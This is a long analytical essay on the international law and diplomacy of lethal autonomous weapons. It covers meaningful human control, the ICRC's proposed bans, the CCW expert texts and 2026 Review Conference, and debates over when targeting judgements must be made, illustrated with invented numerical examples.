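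Meanwhile, reviewers are under pressure to work faster. Under a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September, lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also forbids the services to repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk, and allows interim approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk. This may be a reasonable trade for weapons that shoot down drones, since delay also leads to deaths and the targets are machines. Such haste would be much harder to justify for a munition that searches for vehicles to attack among villages.

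The new organisation could also make the tests less independent. The National Law Review predicts that one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. People who use a weapon know best what a realistic test looks like, but a command with a deadline for fielding weapons has a reason to pass them. The Pentagon's separate office for operational testing sets standards under the 2023 directive and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Keeping that role in the revised directive will matter at least as much to civilians as keeping the words "human judgment".

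## The case for human control that varies with the circumstances

Many governments and the ICRC take a position between the campaigners who reject delegation and the lawyers who would judge it by its results. They accept that a machine may select the particular target, provided that people keep control over the force it applies. The amount and kind of control people need depend on the target, the place and the time. A captain on an empty sea may only have to switch a gun on and stay near the controls, while an officer who sends a munition over villages may have to watch it all the way down. The parties to the CCW accepted a version of this idea by consensus in September 2026, but in November they failed to agree on whether to make it binding law.

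### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 is a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons and is named after the protocol's rule on weapons reviews. In April 2013 it introduced the term "meaningful human control" into the debate. A British minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what people would control and how, since even someone who only programs and launches a weapon controls it in a sense. It called for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

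In a memorandum for CCW diplomats that November, the organisation listed what this would require. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object is being treated as a target, and the likely effects of the strike. A person must actively start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

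The list suits decision-support systems better than autonomous weapons. Someone who approves a proposed target can ask why the software proposed it. A sailor whose Phalanx gun is in automatic mode does nothing to start the attack on a particular missile, unless switching the gun on counts as starting every attack that follows.

Article 36 later defended the word "meaningful" by ruling out the alternatives. Hardly anyone would accept a weapon that applies force with no human control, or one whose operator presses a button whenever a light comes on, with no idea what the weapon will hit. The law therefore has to require more than pressing a button, and "meaningful" is a placeholder until states agree on how much more.

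### Two conditions for control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to fill that place in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for conduct that comes from a process which responds to reasons and which they have made their own. A woman driving to the airport guides her own conduct if she would turn back on hearing that the airline had cancelled her flight. Someone in the grip of a compulsion would drive on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the theory into two conditions for control over a machine:

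1. *Tracking.* The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. "System" here covers the weapon together with its crew and procedures.
2. *Tracing.* For whatever the system does, there must be at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and who also understands that others may justly hold them responsible for it.

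Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon or watch a screen, so a person can have control without being present at the strike. Someone who does fire the weapon can still lack control if the conditions are not met.

One way to check the tracking condition is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes with it. Phalanx meets this condition on a frigate alone in the open sea. The captain wants the gun to destroy whatever is about to hit the ship and leave everything else alone, and the gun's filters discard a missile that veers away or a slow fishing boat. Phalanx also meets the other condition, because the captain has trained with the gun, knows what will draw its fire, and expects to answer for having switched it on.

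The loitering munition that spends two hours looking for howitzers over villages fails on tracking. The officer wants it to destroy howitzers, but not one beside thirty people queuing for bread. The munition behaves the same whether or not the queue is there, and whether or not the gunners have walked out with their hands up. It may also fail on tracing, if the officer first saw it that morning and its engineers cannot predict what its neural network will do. Training could teach the officer about the munition, but it would not change how the munition behaves when civilians are nearby.

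These verdicts depend on the mission as much as on the weapon. In 1991, the presence of USS Missouri was a strong reason for USS Jarrett's Phalanx not to fire at the chaff, but it had no effect on whether the gun fired. The Phalanx therefore failed with another ship nearby, although it passes when its ship is alone at sea. The munition might pass if the officer sent it for ten minutes to a field that a reconnaissance drone had just filmed. The officer would already have considered nearly everything that the munition cannot detect, though the gunners might still surrender within the ten minutes.

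This account explains better than any list of requirements why control should vary with the circumstances, but it sets no threshold. Every weapon, even a rifle bullet, is unresponsive to some reason that could matter, and the two conditions do not specify how unresponsive a weapon may be. Tracing also requires a person who understands the system, and Heyns doubted that any single person would.

### Whether the phrase can serve as a rule

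The American law professor Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that states had endorsed the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it requires. Ten years later, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, and added that each state should decide for itself on the forms and methods, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. A government could sign a treaty on those terms without changing its practices.

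A vague rule can still be usable, since armies already work with "excessive" and "feasible", which are also vague. But officers learn what those words mean from decades of manuals, exercises and occasional court judgments. "Meaningful control" has no such record, and courts are unlikely to build one soon.

A better answer is to write the control down as limits. In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sorted the possible limits into those on the weapon, those on the place where it operates, and those on how people supervise it. The artillery officer could set them loosely or tightly:

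| Limit | Loose mission | Tight mission |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Howitzers, tanks and army lorries | Howitzers |
| Area | Ten square kilometres, with villages | One square kilometre of fields |
| Duration | Two hours | Ten minutes |
| Number of strikes | Twelve munitions, one strike each | One munition, one strike |
| Supervision | None after launch | Live video and a working abort command |

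An invented example shows how the limits combine. Both missions use the howitzer profile, each square kilometre holds three civilian lorries at any moment, and three more arrive there every hour. A munition on the loose mission meets 30 lorries at the start and 60 more over two hours. On the tight mission it meets three at the start and, on average, half a lorry more. If it mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a howitzer, its chance of striking one is about 9% on the loose mission and about 0.35% on the tight one, so the officer has cut the danger to a small fraction without improving the munition. Twelve munitions on the loose mission would hit one lorry between them on average.

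Requiring limits leaves open how strict they should be. The ICRC conceded this to the experts in September 2026, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. The measures it was defending set no maximum area or time. Someone still has to choose the figures, and searching one square kilometre with a market in it endangers more civilians than searching ten of moorland. Still, a superior or an investigator can find out whether a munition stopped searching after ten minutes, which is a kind of check they cannot make on whether an officer's control was meaningful.

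### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the ICRC recommended a treaty with two bans and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. It repeated the call for bans and restrictions in its position paper of December 2025. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), dated August, proposed exact wording for the parts missing from the experts' draft.

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects the users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and limit. A clear example is a munition that keeps learning during its mission. The ban would partly repeat existing law, which a commander already breaks by using a weapon near civilians when its effects cannot be limited. Its main value is that it would prohibit the weapon before anyone had to judge a particular attack.

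The ban on weapons that target people goes further than existing law. It would forbid states to develop or use any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or has a target profile that represents a person. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawfully killing civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that the weapons might also be acquired by armed groups, criminals and police forces, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort.

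The ICRC's proposed ban would protect the conscripts asleep in their desert barracks from a munition that detects human shapes, but not a howitzer crew killed by a munition whose target profile represents the gun. Soldiers' protection would therefore depend on what the sensor is set to detect, which has little to do with how dangerous they are or whether a patrol could have captured them. The ban is easier to defend as a precaution, like the one on mines. Some attacks on soldiers in empty country would be lawful, but the ICRC would prohibit those too because it does not trust armies to confine the weapon to them. Armies would give up a good deal, since most targets in trench warfare are people.

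Users could send weapons that fall outside both bans only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. They would also have to limit the area, duration and scale of the operation, and have it supervised by a person who could intervene and switch the weapon off in time. To explain the restriction on targets, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns to its ordinary route, so that its status as a target changes with its use. The barn at the edge of the village raises the same problem.

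The restriction would affect some wars more than others. An army that fields tanks and radars offers many targets that are military by nature, whereas an armed group that moves in ordinary pickup trucks offers few. A state fighting such a group would have little use for an autonomous weapon under these rules. The ICRC may intend this, since those wars usually take place among civilians.

A harder case is the quadcopter sent into the enemy command centre. The ICRC's rules forbid it both because it targets people and because civilians work in the building. Yet the commander could still lawfully drop the bomb, which would kill more civilians. The ICRC can reply that an operator could fly the quadcopter and choose each target, so that it would not be an autonomous weapon, but this reply fails if the enemy jams the radio link.

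### How the experts' text changed

In 2023, the parties to the CCW told the Group of Governmental Experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a single text in 2024 and kept revising it through 30 days of formal meetings.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, called for "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" and never used the word "meaningful". This control was meant to keep the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) within international law, "including the principles and requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack". The draft left people to weigh civilian harm against military advantage but offered no test for doing so. It asked states to ensure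 the "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular of the effects when the weapon identifies, selects and engages a target.

The same draft prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack its users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It then set out what states should do to keep control:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements
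- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

These are nearly all the limits in the officer's table. But the operative word was "should", and observers at a consultation in January wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). They also objected to the word "significantly", which allows a weapon to change its mission a little. Some regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability and reliability.

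They got part of what they wanted in the draft of 5 June 2026, which the chair included unchanged in the draft report he circulated in July. According to the ICRC's working paper, this version required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. But it dropped the restriction to military objects. The ICRC asked for that restriction back in a stricter form, limited to objects that are military by nature, but still urged states to start treaty negotiations on the June text.

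The last week of talks began on 31 August. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. According to that morning's UN transcript, he did so because some delegations refused the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" would have weakened duties that states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and a possible basis for agreement. Austria regretted the deletion. The chair also tried to keep several contested terms by adding explanations.

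The following evening, with the text unfinished, he proposed that delegates "stop the clock", an old diplomatic device for working past a deadline while keeping the official date. They adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, but it is dated 4 September. According to the chair's summary to the preparatory meeting, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and it specifies how people exercise them. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

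Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to ethics and the weapons' design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states "including Russia and the United States". The loss of predictability matters most, because a commander cannot limit a weapon's effects if nobody can predict them. The requirement that people understand the anticipated effects only partly makes up for this loss.

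The definition fared better. Before the adoption, the chair explained for the record how the Group understood it, in a statement that the UN transcribed. A weapon falls within the definition if it "is capable of" selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. The chair also addressed groups of targets, which US policy leaves unclear. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of objects and the weapon selects which members to strike, it is autonomous. A munition programmed to find howitzers would plainly meet the definition, but the swarm sent after a formation of tanks would still be a hard case once the tanks had scattered.

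### The quarrel over "context-appropriate" control

The chair had asked in 2025 whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Most of the September argument was about this question.

Israel objected to the order of the words in "human judgement and control". Its delegate said that the phrase, as a single concept, invited people to read in a duty of continuous control while the weapon operates. Israel preferred "control and human judgement", because people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. In that order "human" describes only the judgement, and Portugal insisted that the control must be human too. Britain replied that human mechanisms are one part of a wider set of controls,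 and that human judgement is what the law requires. Greece accepted the new order, saying that the text elsewhere made clear who exercises the control.

Singapore objected to a proposed clause that would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. The objection is right about air-defence systems such as Phalanx, but it doesn't apply to a munition that circles for two hours. A clause that varied with the circumstances could have required this capacity for the munition and not for Phalanx.

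Other delegations feared that this flexibility would undermine the rule. Bangladesh pointed to phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account", which in its view risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada confirmed the worry by saying that it did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC took the opposite view, arguing that every measure applies to every autonomous weapon and only the details vary from case to case. The ICRC's reading of "context-appropriate" is more defensible, because a state that could drop the limit on area whenever the context seemed to allow it would not be bound by it.

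Campaigners noticed the change to their phrase, and the UNODA list of events for the session includes a discussion on 1 September about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, had already called for the text to become a legally binding instrument.

Turkey joined the consensus on 4 September, but its statement considerably narrowed what it was agreeing to. Its delegate said the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond the existing law of armed conflict, and do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted the word "must" only to the extent of its own obligations, and denied that the paragraphs reflected settled customary law. It also opposed using the report as a step towards a binding instrument.

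Turkey's reading does not change a text that 128 states adopted, but it is awkward for supporters of human control because the ICRC had said something similar a few days earlier. The ICRC told the experts that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack. This is not a new rule, because users must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. Turkey and the ICRC therefore agree that the requirement comes from existing law, but they differ on how much that law requires. The ICRC's strict answer depends on its view that the user must be able to assess every strike the weapon might make. The text, which both could accept, does not resolve this disagreement.

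### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss would resolve nothing. In a video message on the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for binding rules, which Pope Leo XIV and the ICRC also wanted. Stop Killer Robots sought to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

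The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November by giving a group of governmental experts two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Thöni called the result a significant achievement. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, did too, and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

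About 100 states had backed binding rules, and Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. In September, Russia had argued that existing law fully covers these weapons, that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. These arguments are respectable and close to Schmitt and Thurnher's. Russia's conduct in Geneva was less respectable. It objected to observers, including the European Union, which forced delegates to cancel some formal meetings and talk informally. Diplomats accused Russia of obstructing in bad faith and contrasted it with the Americans, who resisted a binding protocol but looked for a compromise.

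Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report, gives a longer list of states that preferred a non-binding agreement, including South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany, all of which develop such weapons. It also describes European and NATO states as supporting or willing to consider a new protocol, so the camps were probably less sharply divided than the list suggests. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which appeared before the final night, reports that France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. It also reports that Washington wanted any negotiations to run for five years, whereas the ICRC and campaigners wanted them finished in one.

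Military advantage explains much of this resistance. States that already have the technology do not want to limit their use of it, and a state that expects to fight an opponent with autonomous weapons has reason not to sign before that opponent does. The consensus rule gives each of the 128 parties a veto. Russia was prepared to block agreement on the hesitant states' behalf, so they did not need to persuade anyone.

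The numbers are very different in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and such resolutions are not binding. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026)). The full Assembly had adopted the previous year's resolution by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)). Support there has stayed level because it has almost no room to grow. The number of states asking for treaty talks within the CCW is a better measure of change. Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September, already a majority of the parties.

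The new group will work by consensus until 2028, so a majority cannot override objections. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare a separate process, as they did for the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could be much stricter than anything the Geneva talks will produce, but it would probably begin without several of the states building the weapons.

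## Whether the legal judgement comes at activation or at the strike

Suppose the artillery officer activates a loitering munition at 6:00 a.m., and it destroys a vehicle in a lane six kilometres away at 7:20. The rules on attacks require someone to have checked whether the vehicle was a howitzer or farm machinery, whether destroying it offered a definite advantage at that moment, and who else was in the lane. Nobody could check any of this at 6:00, because the vehicle was still in a shed and the munition had not yet selected it. The facts were available by 7:20, but only the munition was tracking the vehicle.

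Any weapon that strikes some time after activation raises a version of this problem. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, ask how far ahead the user may make the legal assessment, how long it stays valid after activation, and whether anyone must renew it while the weapon searches. They found that states had said little in detail, but the common view was that the more changeable the surroundings and the more likely civilians are to be present, the closer to the strike the assessment must be made.

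The ICRC holds that the user must make the whole legal judgement by the time they activate the weapon. Sari replies that nobody can complete it by then, because part of it concerns a target the weapon has not yet chosen.

### The Red Cross test of every possible strike

The ICRC reasons roughly as follows:

1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they may not hand that judgement to a machine.
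2. After activation, by definition, no person takes part in selecting or striking targets.
3. The people responsible must therefore make the judgement before or at activation, so the attack begins at that point.
4. The user does not know which strikes will occur. The user must therefore ensure that every strike that could occur will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period, allowing for any change that is reasonably foreseeable.

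The officer cannot examine all these strikes one by one. The only practical course is to reduce the number of things that could trigger a strike until a single judgement covers them all, which is the reason for the ICRC's proposed limits. A smaller area and a shorter search leave fewer vehicles and bystanders to consider, and a cap on the number of strikes limits the damage if that judgement is wrong.

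The limit to objects that are military by nature follows from the delay between activation and strike, because a target's legal status must not change during that time. Such objects are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. The ICRC points out that a weapon looking for utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed could easily find similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A profile built from a military submarine's sonar signature, shape and course is much less likely to match a merchant ship.

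On this view, if the officer sets the munition to strike a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, the attack is indiscriminate from the start, even if the munition happens to hit only troop carriers. The same is true if the officer has no idea what else might trigger it, and the ICRC compares this to firing blind. To avoid it, the officer has to know whether the sensors work as well at night as by day, and how the munition reacts to decoys and jamming.

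The ICRC adds that instructions issued before activation are not enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues afterward. Those responsible must keep collecting information during the attack where they can. The officer also cannot use the munition's speed as an excuse for skipping a precaution. If another weapon would have left time to warn the village, the officer may have to use that one.

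Taken literally, a test that covers "any and all possible strikes" would rule out every autonomous weapon, since any sensor can give a wrong reading. The ICRC does not seem to intend this, because it also refers to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable" and to a user who is "reasonably satisfied". But it doesn't explain how unlikely an unlawful strike must be before the officer may disregard it.

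### When an attack begins

Most of these rules apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The definition does not specify when an attack starts. Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide this.

One way to decide when the legal judgement comes is to ask when somebody is first in direct danger. That could be when the weapon selects a person or object to strike, or when it identifies them as a possible target. It could also be as soon as the weapon starts comparing everything in its area with its target profile, since from then on everyone there is at risk.

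The other approach is to look for the human act that sets the violence in motion. The ICRC relies partly on this approach and draws an analogy with mines. The CCW's amended protocol on mines closely follows Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it forbids indiscriminate "use" and applies that word to placing a mine. States may therefore have regarded laying a mine as equivalent to attacking, and activating an autonomous weapon resembles laying a mine. But the drafters may equally have changed the word because they doubted that laying a mine was an attack, so the analogy is suggestive at best. It also fits badly if crews activate a weapon at their base and it starts searching only an hour later.

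The United States told the CCW's experts in 2019 that activating a weapon might not by itself be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, says the attack starts only when the weapon releases force against the target it has selected.

The ICRC's version treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack that began at activation. Oddly, this seems to mean that there was no attack if the munition finds nothing and destroys itself, even though the officer had the same duties at six o'clock as if there had been ten attacks. It would be simpler to attach the duties to the decision to activate, whatever happens afterwards. The proportionality rule supports this reading because it forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a commander can have expectations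 about a target that nobody has found yet.

The starting point also matters less than the dispute suggests. Suppose a bus full of refugees drives into the munition's area at seven. If the attack began at six, the duty to cancel or suspend it applies. If the attack has not yet begun, the duty to verify the target still applies. Either way, someone or something has to take account of the bus, and the real disagreement is over whether the munition may do so.

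It can be just as hard to say when an attack ends. Boulanin and colleagues suggest it might end when the weapon is destroyed or deactivated, runs out of ammunition, or stops searching. If the officer changes the target profile while the weapon is in flight, that could count as a new attack, which presumably needs a new legal assessment, or as the old attack resumed, which may not need one.

### Sari's four parts of verification

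Sari starts from Article 57's duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. He divides it into four parts:

1. **Gathering information** about the possible target and the situation around it.
2. **Judging how reliable** that information is.
3. **Legal classification**, which means deciding whether the target counts as a military objective.
4. **Fixing on the individual target**, which means confirming that the thing about to be struck is the thing that the earlier work was about.

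An army can establish that rocket launchers are military objectives, but this does not show that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to that particular vehicle. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have read the law in the same way. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the defence tried to justify attacks by pointing to the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this argument in 2009 and looked at who had been targeted in each incident.

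NATO's targeting procedure also separates approving a target from recognising it. Headquarters staff may approve a target from a file weeks before anyone strikes it. The crew must still recognise the target itself just before firing, and in Sari's view the duty is complete only then. An autonomous weapon takes over this last step, so the officer cannot complete the duty at activation, when there is nothing to recognise.

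Sari concludes that proportionality comes into play later still, only after the weapon has chosen its target, because the rule covers only attacks on military objectives and the expected harm depends on the particular target's surroundings. He says the same of the duty to pick the least dangerous of several possible targets, which cannot be fulfilled until the weapon has ranked the candidates it finds.

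Sari then uses this point against the ICRC's position. If only people may make legal judgements, and part of the judgement has to wait until the weapon has chosen its target, no autonomous weapon can comply with the law. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC would permit some of these weapons under restrictions, so Sari thinks it must give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. He also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks, which the ICRC allows machines to perform, from legal ones. A munition that compares a sensor reading with a profile, to a set level of confidence, is carrying out part of what Article 57 requires.

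The ICRC can partly answer Sari's objection. If everything that could match the target profile is a lawful target, as with Phalanx on an empty sea, confirming the individual target adds nothing legally. This answer fails on a road where the profile might match a lorry, because something then has to check the actual vehicle. Sari's objection is therefore strongest where the ICRC would not allow the weapon anyway.

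He is less convincing on proportionality. An officer who knows that every launcher in the area stands on empty moorland can expect little or no civilian harm without knowing which one the munition will hit. But the officer can't estimate the harm from each strike separately when the launchers' surroundings differ or are unknown.

### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari examines two Israeli weapons under each of the four parts. One, the Harpy, is a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. It flies to an area chosen before launch, where it can search for about two and a half hours. It compares any radar emission it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures and, when it finds a match, dives on the source. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack.

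The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like and recognises it through a camera. In normal use the pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Its maker, Rafael, has said that each user sets its own policy on whether the bomb may strike something else if it cannot find its assigned target. Sari imagines a weapon of this type that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

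| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon of the SPICE-250 type |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detects radar emissions in its area | Scans the area by camera and detects vehicles |
| Judging reliability | Compares each emission with its library, to a confidence level that people set | Compares each vehicle with learned features, to a confidence level that people set |
| Legal classification | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide this before launch for both types of target |
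| Fixing on the individual target | Picks a matching radar and dives on it | Ranks the matches, allocates its attack, tracks the chosen vehicle and confirms the match |

In both cases people do the legal classification beforehand and the machine does much of the rest, but the Harpy has much less to work out. It recognises a radar by the hostile signal that defines the target category, so a correct match comes close to applying the legal decision people have already made. It also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, so Sari sees no need for it to track one object among many.

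The other weapon identifies targets by their appearance. A long tube on a tracked chassis usually indicates a self-propelled gun, but the tube isn't what makes the vehicle a military objective, and a drilling rig might look similar from above. The weapon must also track the right vehicle between detection and strike, even if the vehicle passes behind a barn or joins a queue of traffic. If the software adjusts its own profiles or confidence levels as it learns, it begins to change the legal classification that people thought they had settled before launch.

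### Three ways to comply, and what each costs

If some of the duties arise only after activation, the people who plan the attack must still make sure those duties are met. Sari gives them three options.

An autonomous weapon can send what its sensors have found to an operator, who assesses the expected civilian harm before the strike. This will almost certainly slow the attack, and it requires a communications link that the enemy may jam. If the operator also has to approve the target, the weapon is no longer autonomous for that strike.

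One option is to automate the judgement, so that the weapon assesses proportionality itself. This keeps the speed of autonomous targeting but, as Sari accepts, current AI cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements that the proportionality rule requires.

Alternatively, the weapon can be programmed to withdraw whenever it detects a risk to civilians. It then only has to judge whether an attack might harm them, not how much harm would be excessive. But this rule would often prevent it from attacking. Sari notes that avoiding all risk to civilian objects is harder than avoiding risk to people, since nearly every inhabited landscape has sheds, fences and power lines. An enemy who learned of the rule could protect a launcher by parking it beside a house. The weapon would also have to detect civilians who are out of sight, such as a family indoors.

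The Harpy, as Sari describes it, uses none of these options. It does not refer the strike to a human or assess proportionality, and it breaks off if the radar goes silent but not if a civilian walks past. An officer who wants to use it lawfully has to choose an area where civilians are unlikely to be near any radar it might find. This is the ICRC's method, and Sari's example seems to depend on it.

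Sari argues that where people could feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. But if involving them would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, he would let the machine carry out all four parts, provided that it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. This goes further than either of his examples, in which people still classify the targets. It also gives great weight to the need for speed, and an army can nearly always claim that it needs to act quickly.

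### Ten launchers among 990 lorries

Both positions depend on how often the weapon picks the wrong vehicle. In an invented example, an area holds 10 rocket launchers and 990 lorries of similar size and shape. The weapon detects 95% of the launchers it examines and mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers. It examines each vehicle once, and its errors are independent.

Among 10 launchers and 990 civilian lorries, the system will on average flag 9.5 launchers (95%) and 9.9 lorries (1%). Just over half of its matches will be civilian vehicles, despite the low error rate, because there are 99 lorries for every launcher.

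The officer can change this by narrowing the area or the profile:

| Mission | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged | Share of matches that are launchers | Chance of flagging at least one lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, original profile | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% | Over 99.9% |
| Half the area, same mix of vehicles | 4.75 | 4.95 | 49% | 99% |
| Area with 8 launchers and 92 lorries | 7.6 | 0.92 | 89% | 60% |
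| Whole area, stricter profile | 8.0 | 0.99 | 89% | 63% |
| Area with 8 launchers and 92 lorries, stricter profile | 6.4 | 0.09 | 99% | 9% |

The stricter profile might require the weapon to detect raised launch tubes as well as the right outline. With this profile, the weapon is assumed to detect only 80% of launchers but to mistake only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher.

Halving the area halves the number of mistakes but does not change the proportion of mistakes. To improve the proportion, the officer has to know where the launchers are likely to be, perhaps because a reconnaissance drone has found a wood where the enemy hides them. A limit on area is therefore much more useful when it is based on good intelligence. The stricter profile has a military disadvantage, because two of the ten launchers will escape notice and may go on firing.

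States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. In Sari's survey of military manuals, Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. At 49%, the original mission fails even Norway's test. The missions at 89% pass it but might still fall short of reasonable certainty. Sari rejects a fixed threshold and would let the required certainty vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

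Even the most restricted mission has a 9% chance of flagging a lorry, which is awkward for the ICRC. If that counts as a "possible strike", the mission is unlawful, and so is almost any other with civilian traffic nearby. Otherwise, the ICRC needs to explain what does count. Its proposed treaty would avoid the question by keeping these weapons away from civilians, but a proposal for new law does not settle what the existing rules require.

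Sari has a different problem. The weapon applies the same profile with the same error rates in the first and third missions, yet about half of its matches are launchers in one and about nine in ten are in the other. The difference comes from the traffic, which the weapon cannot assess by examining a single vehicle. Unless it can count the lorries as it goes, a person has to estimate their number before activation and set the required confidence accordingly. So even if the last part of verification takes place at the strike, its quality depends heavily on that earlier human judgement.

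### One attack or many

An officer who must judge "the attack" also needs to know how much fighting the term covers. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons comes from different answers to this question. These weapons are impossible to use lawfully if every shot is an attack that a commander must assess separately. But if everything that follows one activation is a single attack, the law allows a great deal of autonomous activity after one assessment.

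Kwik's example appears in the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024). At noon a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander activates the same weapon against four tanks guarding the main routes into a city, and it fires six more. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, counting tanks gives eight, and counting activations gives two. Kwik counts five, based on how close the strikes are in time and space. Presumably the strikes on the platoon count as one attack, and those on each of the four scattered tanks count as a separate attack.

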